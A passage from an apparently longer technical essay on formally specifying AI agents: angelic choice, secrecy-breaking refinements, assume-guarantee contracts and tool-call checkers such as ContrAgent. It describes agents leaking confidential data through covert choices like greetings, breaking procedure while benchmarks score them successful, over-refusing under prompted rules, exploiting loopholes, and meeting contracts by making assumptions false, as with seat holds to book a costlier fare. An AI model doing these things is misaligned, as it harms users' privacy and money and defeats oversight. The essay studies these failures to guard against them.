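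The evidence is hard to get. If no fare like E was on sale during the thousand trips the traveller watched, a price-minimising agent would have a perfect record but still book E the first time it appeared. The record supports the 1-in-100 figure only if such fares were available and the agent did not book them.

Knowing how an agent makes its choices can be better evidence than a record of its past choices. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023), a paper on planning in logic, treats an agent program's choices as angelic and the environment's reactions as adversarial. This is reasonable for a planner because the agent's actions follow a strategy for completing the program. Treating choices as angelic is justified when whatever makes them checks the options against the specifier's actual goal.

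### Programs with holes

Angelic choice first appeared in the theory of automata and Turing machines, where backtracking can implement it (Ribeiro, 2014, *Angelic Processes*). In 1967 Robert Floyd proposed a "choose" operator for ordinary programs, which Barman and colleagues later adopted. For example, to solve the puzzle of placing *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard, a programmer writes code that chooses a square in each row and asserts that no queen attacks another, without writing how to find the squares. The machine tries one value at each choice. When an assertion fails, it returns to the most recent choice and tries the next value.

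Such a program is a partial specification that a computer can run. The programmer has settled everything except the holes, and search fills those.

Training can also settle the open choices. A programmer might write code that looks up fares, discards those that break the traveller's rules, pays for the chosen fare and sends a report, leaving only the choice of fare to a learner. Over many trips, the learner comes to favour the choices that earn a high reward. The fixed code ensures that the agent can't skip the report or pay twice, but it doesn't affect which of the permitted fares the agent prefers, because that depends on the reward.

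Barman and colleagues use the choose operator as a placeholder for code that the programmer doesn't yet know how to write. In one example, a program has to sort a row of red, white and blue pebbles into the order of the Dutch flag, using only swaps and looking at each pebble's colour at most once. The first version lets the angel choose every swap, and its thousands of successful runs show no obvious pattern. Another version works along the row from left to right. Towards the end of some of its successful runs, the angel moves red pebbles left and blue ones right.

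The programmer turns this pattern into ordinary code, and the angel can no longer find a successful run. The log shows that the program swapped in a blue pebble and then moved past it. The programmer therefore lets the angel decide when to move on, notices that it stays put after swapping away a blue pebble, and adds that rule to the code.

If even an angel can't make a plan work, no code can, but a success shows only that good choices exist for the tested inputs. Barman and colleagues describe a program for reversing a linked list (a chain of items, each pointing to the next) in which the angel's foresight hides a bug. The program overwrites each pointer before reading it, so it should lose track of the rest of the list. The angel avoids this by pointing the first item at the last one, jumping there and working backwards. The programmer can notice the problem because every successful run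 takes at least *n* + 1 steps for a list of *n* items.

*FrAngel* (2018), a system that writes programs automatically, uses angelic choice to avoid wasted work. It first tests a candidate program without settling the conditions in its branches and loops, trying a limited number of paths through the code (55 in the experiments) for each test. It works out the conditions only if the program passes enough tests.

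### Search for language-model agents

*EnCompass* (Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2025) applies angelic choice to agents that use language models. The programmer writes the agent's workflow in Python and puts a marker, called a branchpoint, before each step whose results vary in quality, such as a call to a model. The programmer also adds lines that record a score for the work so far. EnCompass saves the program's state at each branchpoint, so a search algorithm can go back there, call the model again and continue from a different answer. The search returns the result of the best run it finds. Floyd's operator chooses from a given set of values, but a model has too many possible answers to list, so EnCompass can only sample them.

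In the main test, an agent translated software from Java to Python, one file and one method at a time. Li and colleagues compared six search strategies on a program of 622 lines. Beam search, which keeps several of the most promising partial translations at each step and continues from those, did best when used at both the file and method levels. Its lead over beam search at the file level alone could easily have been chance (p = 0.2), but it clearly beat the other four strategies. On four larger programs, it also did better overall than two simpler strategies at about the same cost. Adding this search to the agent took 75 new lines of code with EnCompass and 423 without it.

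The universities involved describe the gain in accuracy differently. MIT News' *Helping AI agents search to get best results from LLMs* reports a "boost of 15 to 40 percent" across five programs, with 16 times as many model calls as the agent made without search. Caltech's *Helping AI systems recover from mistakes and find optimal solutions* reports a rise from 15 percent to 40 percent. In the paper, accuracy is how often the Java and Python versions produced the same output on test inputs. The inputs came from a script that the model wrote, because the original software came with few tests.

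EnCompass is therefore angelic only with respect to the score the programmer records. A translation could match on all the generated inputs and still be wrong on others. If a booking agent recorded low prices as its score, more search would make the agent more likely to find E. The programmer still has to supply good scores, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

This kind of search also depends on being able to undo actions. Li and colleagues used Git, a system that stores successive versions of files, to stop one branch of the search from overwriting another's work. A booking agent can't cancel the colleague's seat, see how that turns out and then go back. EnCompass is also meant for agents whose workflow a programmer has written in code, not for those in which the model decides the whole sequence of steps.

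### Turning angelic choices into code

A finished program has to make definite choices, so a developer who replaces an angelic choice with code removes all its options but one. Refinement, however, allows angelic options to be added but not removed. Mamouras traces this observation to Celiku and von Wright's *Implementing angelic nondeterminism* (2003). Under the angelic reading, for instance, the choice among the five itineraries can meet a goal of zero harm and can also meet a goal of a 210-euro price. Code that always books B meets the first goal but not the second, so it isn't a refinement. It is still correct for a traveller whose only goal was to do no harm.

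Celiku and von Wright show that such a replacement can preserve correctness when the developer takes the context into account. As Barman and colleagues explain, the developer strengthens the angelic specification until any value that satisfies it will do, then treats the choice as demonic and refines it in the usual way. The traveller who wants no harm could add the condition "the itinerary is A or B", so that even a demonic choice would be harmless. However, the developer has to reason by hand about what the rest of the program requires to find the right condition.

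Angelic choices can also depend on one another. If one hole in a travel program determines the arrival airport and another sets where the taxi waits, two teams that fill them separately risk a mismatch. Barman and colleagues suggest adding assertions until each input has only one successful run. Each choice then has only one right answer, so the programmer can write the code for each separately.

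Mamouras instead keeps the rules of the game fixed and derives the angel's strategy along with the proof that it works. The proof records what the angel should do at each choice, and the method can prove every guarantee that holds for the abstract programs Mamouras considers. Its computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The method also counts a run that never finishes as a win for the angel, so it could prove that a booking agent never completes a harmful booking, but not that the agent ever completes any booking.

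## Properties that are lost when choices are narrowed

Deleting options from a demonic choice keeps every guarantee about the final state, but it can destroy other useful properties that depend on those options being possible. Secrecy is the best-known example.

### The refinement paradox

*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) divides a program's variables into visible ones, which an observer can read, and hidden ones, which the observer can only try to work out. Let *v* be visible and *h* hidden, and let *T* be the set of values that either may take. The program "choose *v* from *T*" may set *v* to anything in *T*, and someone who sees the result learns nothing about *h*. The program "set *v* to *h*" is an ordinary refinement of that free choice, because it also gives *v* a value in *T*, but it reveals *h* completely.

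Researchers call this the refinement paradox, though some doubt that it is one. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) points out that refinement preserves the properties a specification describes, but not properties of the specification itself. "Choose *v* from *T*" conceals *h* but doesn't require that *h* be concealed. McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, add that ordinary refinement doesn't preserve a program's speed either. They also cite the computer scientist A. W. Roscoe, who thought it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure when it is allowed to behave insecurely. On that view the free choice was never secure, because it allowed copying *h*. The specifier probably meant "choose *v* without looking at *h*", which the usual specification languages cannot express.

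### One run or all of them

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) work out which properties refinement can break. They call the sequence of states in one run a trace, and model a system as the set *M* of all traces it can produce. A trace property is a set *P* of acceptable traces, and a system has the property when *M* ⊆ *P*. A hyperproperty is a set *C* of acceptable systems, and a system has it when *M* ∈ *C*.

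"The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because you can check it one run at a time. "The output does not depend on the secret" is a hyperproperty, because checking it requires comparing possible runs. A run in which the secret and the output are both 1 reveals the secret only if the system could not have produced the same output with a different secret.

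In this model, refining a system *M* means deleting traces, so the new system *M*′ is a subset of *M*. If *M* ⊆ *P*, then *M*′ ⊆ *P*, so the trace property still holds. But *M* ∈ *C* does not imply *M*′ ∈ *C*, because *C* can contain a set of traces without containing all its subsets. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit.

| Secret | Output | Original system | Always outputs 0 | Always outputs the secret |
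|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | possible | possible | possible |
| 0 | 1 | possible | deleted | deleted |
| 1 | 0 | possible | possible | deleted |
| 1 | 1 | possible | deleted | possible |

The narrower system that always outputs 0 and the one that outputs the secret both refine the original, but an observer learns the secret only from the second.

Refinement preserves a hyperproperty whenever every subset of an acceptable system's possible runs is also acceptable. Suppose a system splits a key into several shares and must never output all of them, however many times it runs. Refinement only removes possible runs, which can't expose another share, so the system still meets this requirement.

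Roscoe and two colleagues based a different repair on a hyperproperty of this sort. They required the system to look deterministic to the observer, which leaves no visible choice for a later refinement to exploit. The company in the next example would then have to settle on one greeting from the start. Guttman raises another difficulty in *Information Flow, Distributed Systems, and Refinement, by Example*. People seldom want to block all information. A president's buyer should learn what the president had for breakfast, to restock the larder, but not whom she vetted for the court. Guttman finds no evident way for the determinism approach to express which facts may be released.

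### Eight greetings

A company lets its support assistant open a reply with any of eight greetings. The assistant can read the customer's confidential record, which has three yes-or-no fields for missed payments, disability and threats to sue. These fields have eight possible combinations, so the assistant could use a different greeting for each. A contractor who handles the outgoing mail and has worked out the pattern could then read all three fields from the greeting. Every reply would still open with a permitted greeting, so a filter that checked replies one at a time would find nothing wrong.

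Each choice among the eight greetings can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. McIver and Morgan define a program's capacity as the most it can reveal about the hidden variable under any way of settling its open choices. For a free choice of a visible value, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of visible options or hidden values, whichever is smaller. Ten greetings could therefore reveal 30 bits of a large enough record, which is enough for any nine-digit account number, but even a thousand could reveal only one bit if the record held a single yes-or-no field.

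This can happen without anyone intending it. If training rewards the assistant for satisfied customers, it may learn to greet people in arrears more gently, and the gentle greeting then reveals that they are in arrears. An assistant that chooses its greeting based on the customer's record refines the company's rule just as much as one that always writes "Hello".

Researchers have found similar leaks in agents that use web browsers. *AgentTell* (2026) shows that which option an agent clicks can reveal private facts about its user, even when the agent has explicit privacy instructions. The user sees a finished task, often with a false assurance that the information stayed private. These tests used simple synthetic websites, but *SPILLage* (2026) found that agents also disclosed too much on live websites with no attacker involved. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*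 (2025) reports that the sequence of sites a research agent visits can reveal what the user asked, so an observer may not need to see the pages. *AgentTell* recommends that agents pick the more general option when a general and a specific one would both complete the task, which for the support assistant means writing "Hello" to everyone.

### Unpredictability, fairness and room for others

Suppose a company tells an agent to inspect a warehouse at any hour of the night. An agent that always goes at 02:00 obeys the instruction, but thieves soon learn when to stay away. The company can prevent this by specifying probabilities. McIver and Morgan explain that a developer may refine a demonic choice between heads and tails into "always heads", but can refine a fair coin flip only into another fair coin flip.

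Narrowing can also make an arbitrary choice unfair. A hospital might let an agent give each weekend shift to any of five nurses, and the agent might always pick the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. Each assignment is permitted, but one nurse works every weekend. Whether refinement can cause this depends on what counts as a run. If a run is one weekend, fairness is a hyperproperty, which refinement can break. But "nobody works more than eleven weekends" is a trace property when a run is a whole year, so every refinement preserves it.

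Clarkson and Schneider draw the same distinction for response times. A limit on the average within each run is a trace property, but a limit on the average over all runs is a hyperproperty. If three runs take 0.2, 0.4 and 2.1 seconds, the average is 0.9 seconds. Deleting the fastest run raises the average to 1.25 seconds, so the system no longer meets a one-second limit.

Other people may rely on an agent sometimes leaving things alone. An agent that may book any of three meeting rooms could always take the only one with video equipment, even though its colleagues had counted on that room sometimes being free. In Clarkson and Schneider's formal example of such a property, at least one run from each starting state must terminate. Non-conflicting strategies, which leave others able to meet their own obligations, are another example. The required steps of a modal transition system protect some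 of these possibilities, since every refinement must keep those steps.

### The shadow

Morgan fixes this by tracking what the observer doesn't know and forbidding refinements that reduce it. Each state gets a third component, the shadow *H*, alongside *v* and *h*. *H* is the set of values that *h* could still have, given the program's text and everything the observer has seen.

Suppose *h* may be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the program sets *v* to the remainder of *h* on division by 2, an observer who sees that *v* is 0 knows that *h* is 0 or 2, and the shadow shrinks to {0, 2}. If the program sets *v* to *h*, the shadow shrinks to a single value. If the program chooses *v* freely from a fixed set, the shadow does not change.

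Program *Q* is an ignorance-preserving refinement of *P* if, from every starting state, for each outcome (*v*, *h*, *H*₂) of *Q*, *P* has an outcome (*v*, *h*, *H*₁) with *H*₁ ⊆ *H*₂. The values of *v* and *h* must match, as in ordinary refinement, and the observer's ignorance may grow but not shrink. "Set *v* to *h*" leaves the shadow {*h*}, so it no longer refines "choose *v* from *T*" unless the observer already knew *h*.

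The company's greeting rule leaves all eight combinations in the shadow. Always writing "Hello" also leaves all eight, so it is still a valid refinement. Writing a separate greeting for each combination is not a valid refinement, because it leaves only one. Even a single special greeting for customers in arrears is invalid, because it leaves only four.

Because the definition compares two programs, a specification may release some information on purpose. In a protocol devised by the cryptographer Ron Rivest, Alice holds two messages and Bob obtains the one he chooses. Alice must not learn which he chose, and Bob must learn nothing about the other message. Ordinary refinement allows Alice to send both messages and let Bob pick, because he ends up with the right one. Ignorance-preserving refinement rules this out because Bob could read the other message. Morgan derives Rivest's protocol from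 the one-line specification "Bob gets the message he chose", and needs no separate proof that it keeps the other message from Bob.

### What the repair costs

Removing the paradox requires making some ordinary refinements invalid. Morgan keeps all those that involve only visible variables, so that a developer can make a local change without searching the whole program for hidden variables. Keeping these refinements requires assuming a stronger observer.

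Suppose a program sets *v* to *h* and then resets *v* to 0. An observer who saw only the final value would learn nothing about *h*. If the program then ends with "choose *v* from *T*", this free choice overwrites *v*, so a developer may drop the reset and then refine the choice into leaving *v* as it is. Both steps involve only *v*, so both are valid, and what remains is "set *v* to *h*". Valid steps can't reduce the observer's ignorance, so the original program must already have revealed *h*. Morgan's observer therefore remembers every value that *v* has had. McIver and Morgan (2009), in *The thousand-and-one cryptographers*, give a practical reason for this assumption, which is that a second developer working separately may later add a line that copies *v* before the reset, without asking.

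The analysis must also assume that the observer sees which branch a program takes. Suppose a program tests whether *h* is 0 and then chooses *v* from {0, 1} on either branch. A developer may refine one branch to *v* := 0 and the other to *v* := 1. The value of *v* then reveals the result of the test, so the test has to count as a disclosure.

These assumptions are strict for a support assistant. If the reply field is visible, the assistant reveals a customer's arrears by typing them into it, even if it deletes them before sending. It also reveals arrears if it consults a different style guide for customers who have them, even if both guides allow all eight greetings. A developer can relax the assumptions by marking a passage as atomic, so that the observer sees only the states before and after it, but then nobody may refine anything inside the passage. Morgan argues that any reasonable definition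 of refinement must impose this restriction.

### Later work

The shadow records which values are possible but not how likely they are. Suppose the eight combinations are equally common, and the assistant uses the matching greeting 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time. Every combination remains possible after every greeting, so the shadow still has eight members. But an observer who sees the greeting and guesses the matching combination is right 93% of the time, while one who hasn't seen it is right 12.5% of the time. Language models usually sample their words, so a partial leak like this is more likely than a perfect code.

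*Abstractions of non-interference security* (Hoang, McIver and colleagues, 2012) uses a form of refinement in which a replacement must not raise the observer's chance of guessing correctly in any surrounding program. It also shows that some proofs made with plain shadows still hold when probabilities matter, provided that the hidden values start out equally likely and the programs use a restricted language. *Hidden-Markov Program Algebra with iteration* (McIver, Meinicke and Morgan, 2011) extends the probabilistic theory to programs with loops.

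Programs that run at the same time can leak information through their intermediate steps. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a message queue that adds one to a counter before checking whether the sender has permission, and subtracts one if not. The final state is correct, but another program can read the counter in between and learn that somebody tried to send. Senders can also see when the queue is full, which reveals something about the receiver. Ordinary refinement accepts this queue because it holds the right messages. Sun and colleagues found both leaks in the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep programs apart. Their method allows a step to reveal information only if the corresponding step in the specification reveals it too and the security policy treats both steps the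 same way. They proved a corrected version secure with little more work than an ordinary refinement proof.

*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) defines a stronger refinement, for data that several programs share, that preserves every hyperproperty, not only secrecy, even if an adversary decides which program runs next. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) shows that the proof technique behind this result can fail for properties of infinite runs that require something good to happen eventually.

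Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language-model agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) attaches security labels to an agent's data and proves that secrets can't influence what an observer sees except as the labels allow. The policy holds even if the model is fully compromised, as long as the model's plan never declares untrusted data trustworthy. The two attacks that succeeded in the tests relied on such a declaration.

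*PACE* (2026), which limits what agents may do with their tools, uses this kind of secrecy as a standard for comparison and doesn't claim to achieve it. A proof would have to compare pairs of runs that differ only in the secret, which requires an adequate model of both runs. A tool's code doesn't provide such a model, because it need not determine which inputs the agent will choose. The company can avoid this problem for its greetings by having separate code choose the greeting without access to the record. The rest of the reply still depends on the record and needs its own protection.

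## Contracts that state what the agent owes and when

A booking agent can keep a trip under 600 euros only if the prices it sees are correct. If an airline lists a seat at 590 euros and then charges 640, the trip breaks the traveller's rule, but the airline is at fault. An assume-guarantee contract separates the two responsibilities by stating an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet whenever the assumption holds.

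*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) traces contracts to program verification, and specifically to the preconditions and postconditions of Floyd-Hoare logic, which Bertrand Meyer popularised among programmers as "design by contract". Those conditions describe a program before and after it runs. A car's braking system keeps interacting with its surroundings, so its contract has to describe behaviour over time. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport did early work on such contracts, and research grew quickly in the 2000s. Manufacturers are interested in contracts because they assemble parts from many suppliers. Benveniste and colleagues report that projects often fail because nobody wrote down the conditions under which a part would work.

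### Assumptions and guarantees

A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*). The assumption *A* is the set of behaviours in which the environment does its part, and the guarantee *G* is the set in which the agent does. (The italic letters have nothing to do with itineraries A and G.) If *M* is the set of behaviours an agent can produce, the agent is a valid implementation when

*M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*

where ¬*A* contains every behaviour outside *A*. Everything the agent does must therefore either satisfy the guarantee or happen when the assumption has failed. An environment is valid when all its behaviours are in *A*. A contract is consistent if it has at least one valid implementation, and compatible if it has at least one valid environment. A contract that assumes something impossible is consistent, since any agent satisfies it, but it isn't compatible.

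Suppose the traveller's contract assumes that the fare list is accurate and guarantees a trip that costs at most 600 euros and arrives by 09:00. If a behaviour consists only of the state of the list (accurate or wrong) and the itinerary booked, there are 2 × 7 = 14 behaviours. The contract permits 12 of them and forbids only the two in which the agent books F or G from an accurate list.

The agent's freedom thus depends on the environment. If the list is accurate, the agent may choose only among the five itineraries that meet the guarantee, but if the list is wrong, it may book any of the seven. In a fuller description of the world, the contract would then also permit it to buy ten seats or empty the traveller's account, because a failed assumption, like a false precondition, releases the agent from every duty in the contract. This is especially worrying if the agent can make the assumption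 false itself.

The traveller can limit the damage by not making every duty depend on the same assumption. "Buy at most one seat" makes sense whatever the fare list contains, so it can go into a second contract with no assumptions. An agent bound by both contracts may still book F from a wrong list, but it must never buy two seats.

### Replacing and combining contracts

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, so (*A*₁, *G*₁) refines (*A*₂, *G*₂) when *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ and *G*₁ ⊆ *G*₂. Before the guarantees are compared, each must be saturated, which means adding the behaviours in which its own assumption fails. Saturation doesn't change which agents satisfy a contract, but without it two contracts satisfied by the same agents can look different. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, used the proof assistant Coq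 to prove that this test is correct, meaning that every agent that satisfies the refining contract also satisfies the original, and every environment that suits the original also suits the refining contract.

For example, a new booking agent might guarantee a trip under 500 euros and confirm each price with the airline before paying, so that it no longer needs an accurate price list. Its contract refines the traveller's. But the lower price limit excludes A and B, the only two harmless itineraries, so the average harm of a random pick rises from 4.6 to (1 + 2 + 20) / 3, or about 7.7.

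Contracts are most useful when several agents share a job. Suppose the travel company's search and payment components are separate agents. The search agent assumes that the fare list is accurate and guarantees that any itinerary it passes on satisfies the traveller's rules. The payment agent assumes this and guarantees to pay the agreed price exactly once. Since the search agent guarantees what the payment agent assumes, the traveller only has to ensure that the fare list is accurate.

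The general formula for combining two saturated contracts gives the same answer:

guarantee: *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

assumption: (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

The first part of the assumption requires an accurate list and an itinerary that satisfies the rules. The second part adds every case in which one of the agents breaks its own contract. These include the case where the list is accurate but the itinerary breaks the rules, which can happen only if the search agent is at fault. So if both agents keep their contracts, the combined contract only has to assume that the list is accurate. Two companies can build the agents separately, and the pair will satisfy the combined contract as long as each agent satisfies its own.

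Contracts need more care when agents rely on each other. Suppose a buyer's agent guarantees to pay if the seller ships, and a seller's agent guarantees to ship if the buyer pays. If neither does anything, both have kept their contracts. We can see the problem in the formula, where the combined contract assumes that at least one of them acts. One side has to make an unconditional promise, or a third party has to hold the money.

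Designers can also derive the contract for a missing part from the contract for the whole system and the contracts for the parts they already have. *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* describes how to calculate the specification that leaves the missing part's builder the most freedom.

### Checking each tool call

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which applies such contracts to language-model agents. ContrAgent treats an agent's behaviour as a sequence of tool calls, the requests through which a model sends an email or issues a refund. It describes each call with a fixed set of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent is calling the refund tool or whether the amount is below a limit. The tests are ordinary code and do not use a model. Assumptions may use only tests whose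 results depend on the environment, such as tests of what a tool returned or which permissions the caller has. Guarantees may also use tests whose results depend on the agent's own actions.

The contracts combine these tests in temporal logic, which adds "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. One example requires an approval, forbids any refund before it and limits refunds to $42. ContrAgent turns each contract into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state with every call. This example needs only three states: waiting for approval, approved and failed. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after approval, the amount fails the test and would move the automaton to the failed state, so ContrAgent blocks the call before any money leaves. It then tells the agent which contract was involved and, where possible, what to do instead.

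Blocking works for things an agent must not do, but it can't make an agent act. If a contract requires a confirmation after every refund, no single call breaks it, because the agent might still send the confirmation later. ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfinished duties and records a failure if the session ends before they are done. It also reports failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees, and can withhold a tool result that would violate an assumption. Withholding the result doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

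Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. The written procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that were blocked. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Each cell in the table gives success, then safety, in per cent.

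| Safeguard | All tasks | 1–2 rules | 10 or more rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 / 32 | 93 / 79 | 100 / 0 |
| Rules in the prompt | 64 / 94 | 87 / 100 | 18 / 84 |
| Second model judges each call | 24 / 98 | 68 / 100 | 6 / 96 |
| ContrAgent | 90 / 98 | 78 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent much safer, but it also made the agent refuse many permitted actions, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. The judging model was even more restrictive. With only one or two rules, however, the prompt was as safe as the contracts and completed more of the permitted tasks. Contracts became worthwhile as procedures grew longer. They also added less delay, about 0.14 seconds per task compared with 0.9 for the prompt and 1.3 for the judge.

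With a weaker model, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%, while the agent under contracts stayed at 98%. Contracts block a call regardless of how well the model understands the rules. Success still depends on the model, and under contracts it fell from 90% to 68% with the weaker one. Even the stronger model sometimes gave up after a blocked call, which explains most of its drop in success in healthcare.

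When Xiao and colleagues replayed their contracts over 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the same benchmark, the contracts caught about 75%, so the 98% is not the share of unsafe behaviour that contracts catch. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the main live test, they caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to cases that the contracts didn't cover. The contracts raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

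### Right result, wrong procedure

The same automata can check whether a finished run that got the right result also followed the rules. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for 37 policy rules and checked 4,464 recorded runs of τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, which scores an agent by the final state of the database. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, succeeded in all four attempts on 60% of retail tasks, 36% of airline tasks and 25% of telecom tasks. On every task where it succeeded all four times, it broke at least one rule along the way.

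Most of this came from a single rule. All three policies forbid writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 broke that rule in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without the rule, its scores for both succeeding and following procedure were 59%, 26% and 19%, much closer to its scores on results alone. Other violations look more serious, such as o4-mini acting before it looked up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful telecom runs. The final database can be correct even though the agent guessed, but the same guess could be wrong in another run.

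A contract over tool calls can check the recipient of an email and search the text for a pattern, but it can't determine whether the email is cruel or misleading. In a test on 571 recorded conversations from R-Judge, a benchmark of agent risks, contracts found 87% of the unsafe ones. Those they missed were unsafe because of what was said rather than the procedure the agent followed. Xiao and colleagues also left out τ²-bench rules that required facts from the database. The checker's answers are reproducible, but their accuracy depends on the reports it receives from the agent's software and on the formulas it checks, which a language model drafted from policy documents and people reviewed.

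### Proof before action

Writing rules for individual calls gets harder when safety depends on the calls' combined effect. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the parties state what must stay true, and the agent attaches to each call a formal proof that the call keeps it true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before running the call. Checking a proof is easy even though finding it may be hard, so the agent can do the finding without anyone having to trust it.

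In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three hotel nights and a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent share the passport only with the consulate. It sets no limit on any single payment, so after a 900-euro booking the agent may divide the remaining 1,100 as it likes, provided it can prove that each payment, with fees, stays within the total. In the illustrated session, the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses because no valid proof exists. The Airlock also holds the agency's 300-euro fee and releases it only when the agent proves that the rooms are booked and the visa granted, so neither side has to trust the other to act first.

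The Airlock writes the statement to be proved. Let *C* be the contract's conditions and let *D*(*s*, *s*′) mean that, according to the tool's description, the call can take the world from state *s* to state *s*′. For every state *s* that satisfies *C* and matches what the agent can see, the proof must establish:

(∃*s*′. *D*(*s*, *s*′)) ∧ (∀*s*′. *D*(*s*, *s*′) ⇒ *C*(*s*′))

The second half is a weakest precondition that treats the world's choices as demonic, since the conditions must hold whatever the tool does. They must hold during the call as well as after it. The first half excludes any call for which the description covers no outcome. Otherwise, such a call would pass the second half automatically, as a miracle would, and the agent could run it with no guarantee about its effects.

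Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold from when the contract starts until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The proof assumes that the checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as designed, that its own background actions preserve the conditions, and that the tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do. Protecting the family in the real world also requires that the Airlock's records match reality, that the written conditions are enough to keep the family safe, and that the agent can act only through the Airlock. For example, if a hotel charges a fee that its tool description omits, the family can pay more than 2,000 euros even though every proof is correct.

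The written conditions are the weakest point when the agent is an optimizer. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agent optimizing within these conditions will push exactly where meeting them doesn't provide the intended protection. For instance, a booking agent could easily prove that itinerary E meets the traveller's two rules.

### Guarantees with a probability

No one can prove that a language model will always interpret an instruction correctly, so some researchers settle for contracts that hold with a stated probability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of three, in which each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. In its example, a language model directs a care robot to visit three residents' rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions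 and house rules before the robot looks at the building. The second checks that the robot is certified for current conditions, and cancels the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there. The third limits speed and force while the robot moves.

If each of the three layers works with probability 0.95, the chance that at least one fails is at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, even if the failures are related. The robot is therefore safe with probability at least 0.85. The exact probability that all three work is the chance that the first works, times the chance that the second works given that the first did, times the chance that the third works given that the first two did.

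Bensalem and colleagues also give a sharper bound, which adds back the probability of each pair of layers failing together, but it can overstate safety. If one fault breaks all three layers at once 5% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong, the robot is safe 95% of the time, but the formula gives 0.85 + 3 × 0.05 = 1. Using the same language model in several layers could produce such a fault.

The arithmetic of the other bounds is sound, but nobody yet has reliable numbers to put into them. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical methods, which assume independent samples, don't apply directly. The probabilities also have to be measured again whenever the model changes, and they apply only while the assumptions hold. Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly wrong, but this requires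 measuring how far one behaviour is from another, and nobody has a way to do that for the meaning of a plan.

### Contracts in existing agent software

Most agent software has no explicit contracts, though its code still relies on the model to behave in certain ways. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. For each call, one AI agent worked out what the surrounding program should check, using a description of the call's purpose but not the code. A second agent read the code and listed what the program did check. A third compared the two lists, and human reviewers checked the work at every stage.

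At 82% of the call sites, the program ran checks both before and after the call. Only 5.3% met every requirement on the expected list, and 63% of the individual requirements were unmet or only partly met. Programs usually checked whether a reply had the right format, and less often whether its content was acceptable. Of the constraints written into prompts, 67% were only requests to the model, with no code to verify them. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, Gemini CLI allows the call.

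The expected lists are informed judgments, and other reviewers might have drawn up somewhat different ones. Weng and colleagues judged only 290 of the 1,697 gaps to be exploitable, and for 114 of those the missing check would have blocked or narrowed the attack. These 114 gaps amounted to 60 distinct weaknesses, and the researchers triggered 38 of them in tests. Some needed no attacker. For example, JARVIS, an agent that picks other models to do its work, chose one outside its list of candidates in all five runs.

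Adding the missing check to the code stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and completely closed 23 of the weaknesses. Some of the others remained partly open because telling a good reply from a bad one required judging what the reply meant, which no simple check could do.

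## Agents that meet a contract by making its assumptions false

An assume-guarantee contract has the logical form "if *A* then *G*", which is true whenever *A* is false. An agent that can influence *A* can therefore satisfy the contract either by making *G* true or by making *A* false, and the contract includes no preference between the two.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured during the match. The coach can keep this promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

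The booking agent could do something similar, because its contract assumes that the fare list is accurate. If airlines raise their prices when seats become scarce, the agent can make the list wrong by placing temporary holds on seats. It is then free to book itinerary F at 640 euros, which would benefit an agent that earned a commission on the fare.

### A system that never grants anything

Bloem and colleagues write about reactive synthesis, in which a tool reads a specification and automatically builds a controller, a program that keeps responding to its surroundings. The controller must meet the specification however the environment behaves. In one of their examples, the environment makes requests (*r*) and the system gives grants (*g*):

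(GF *r* ∧ G(*r* → X(¬*r* W *g*))) → G(*r* → X *g*)

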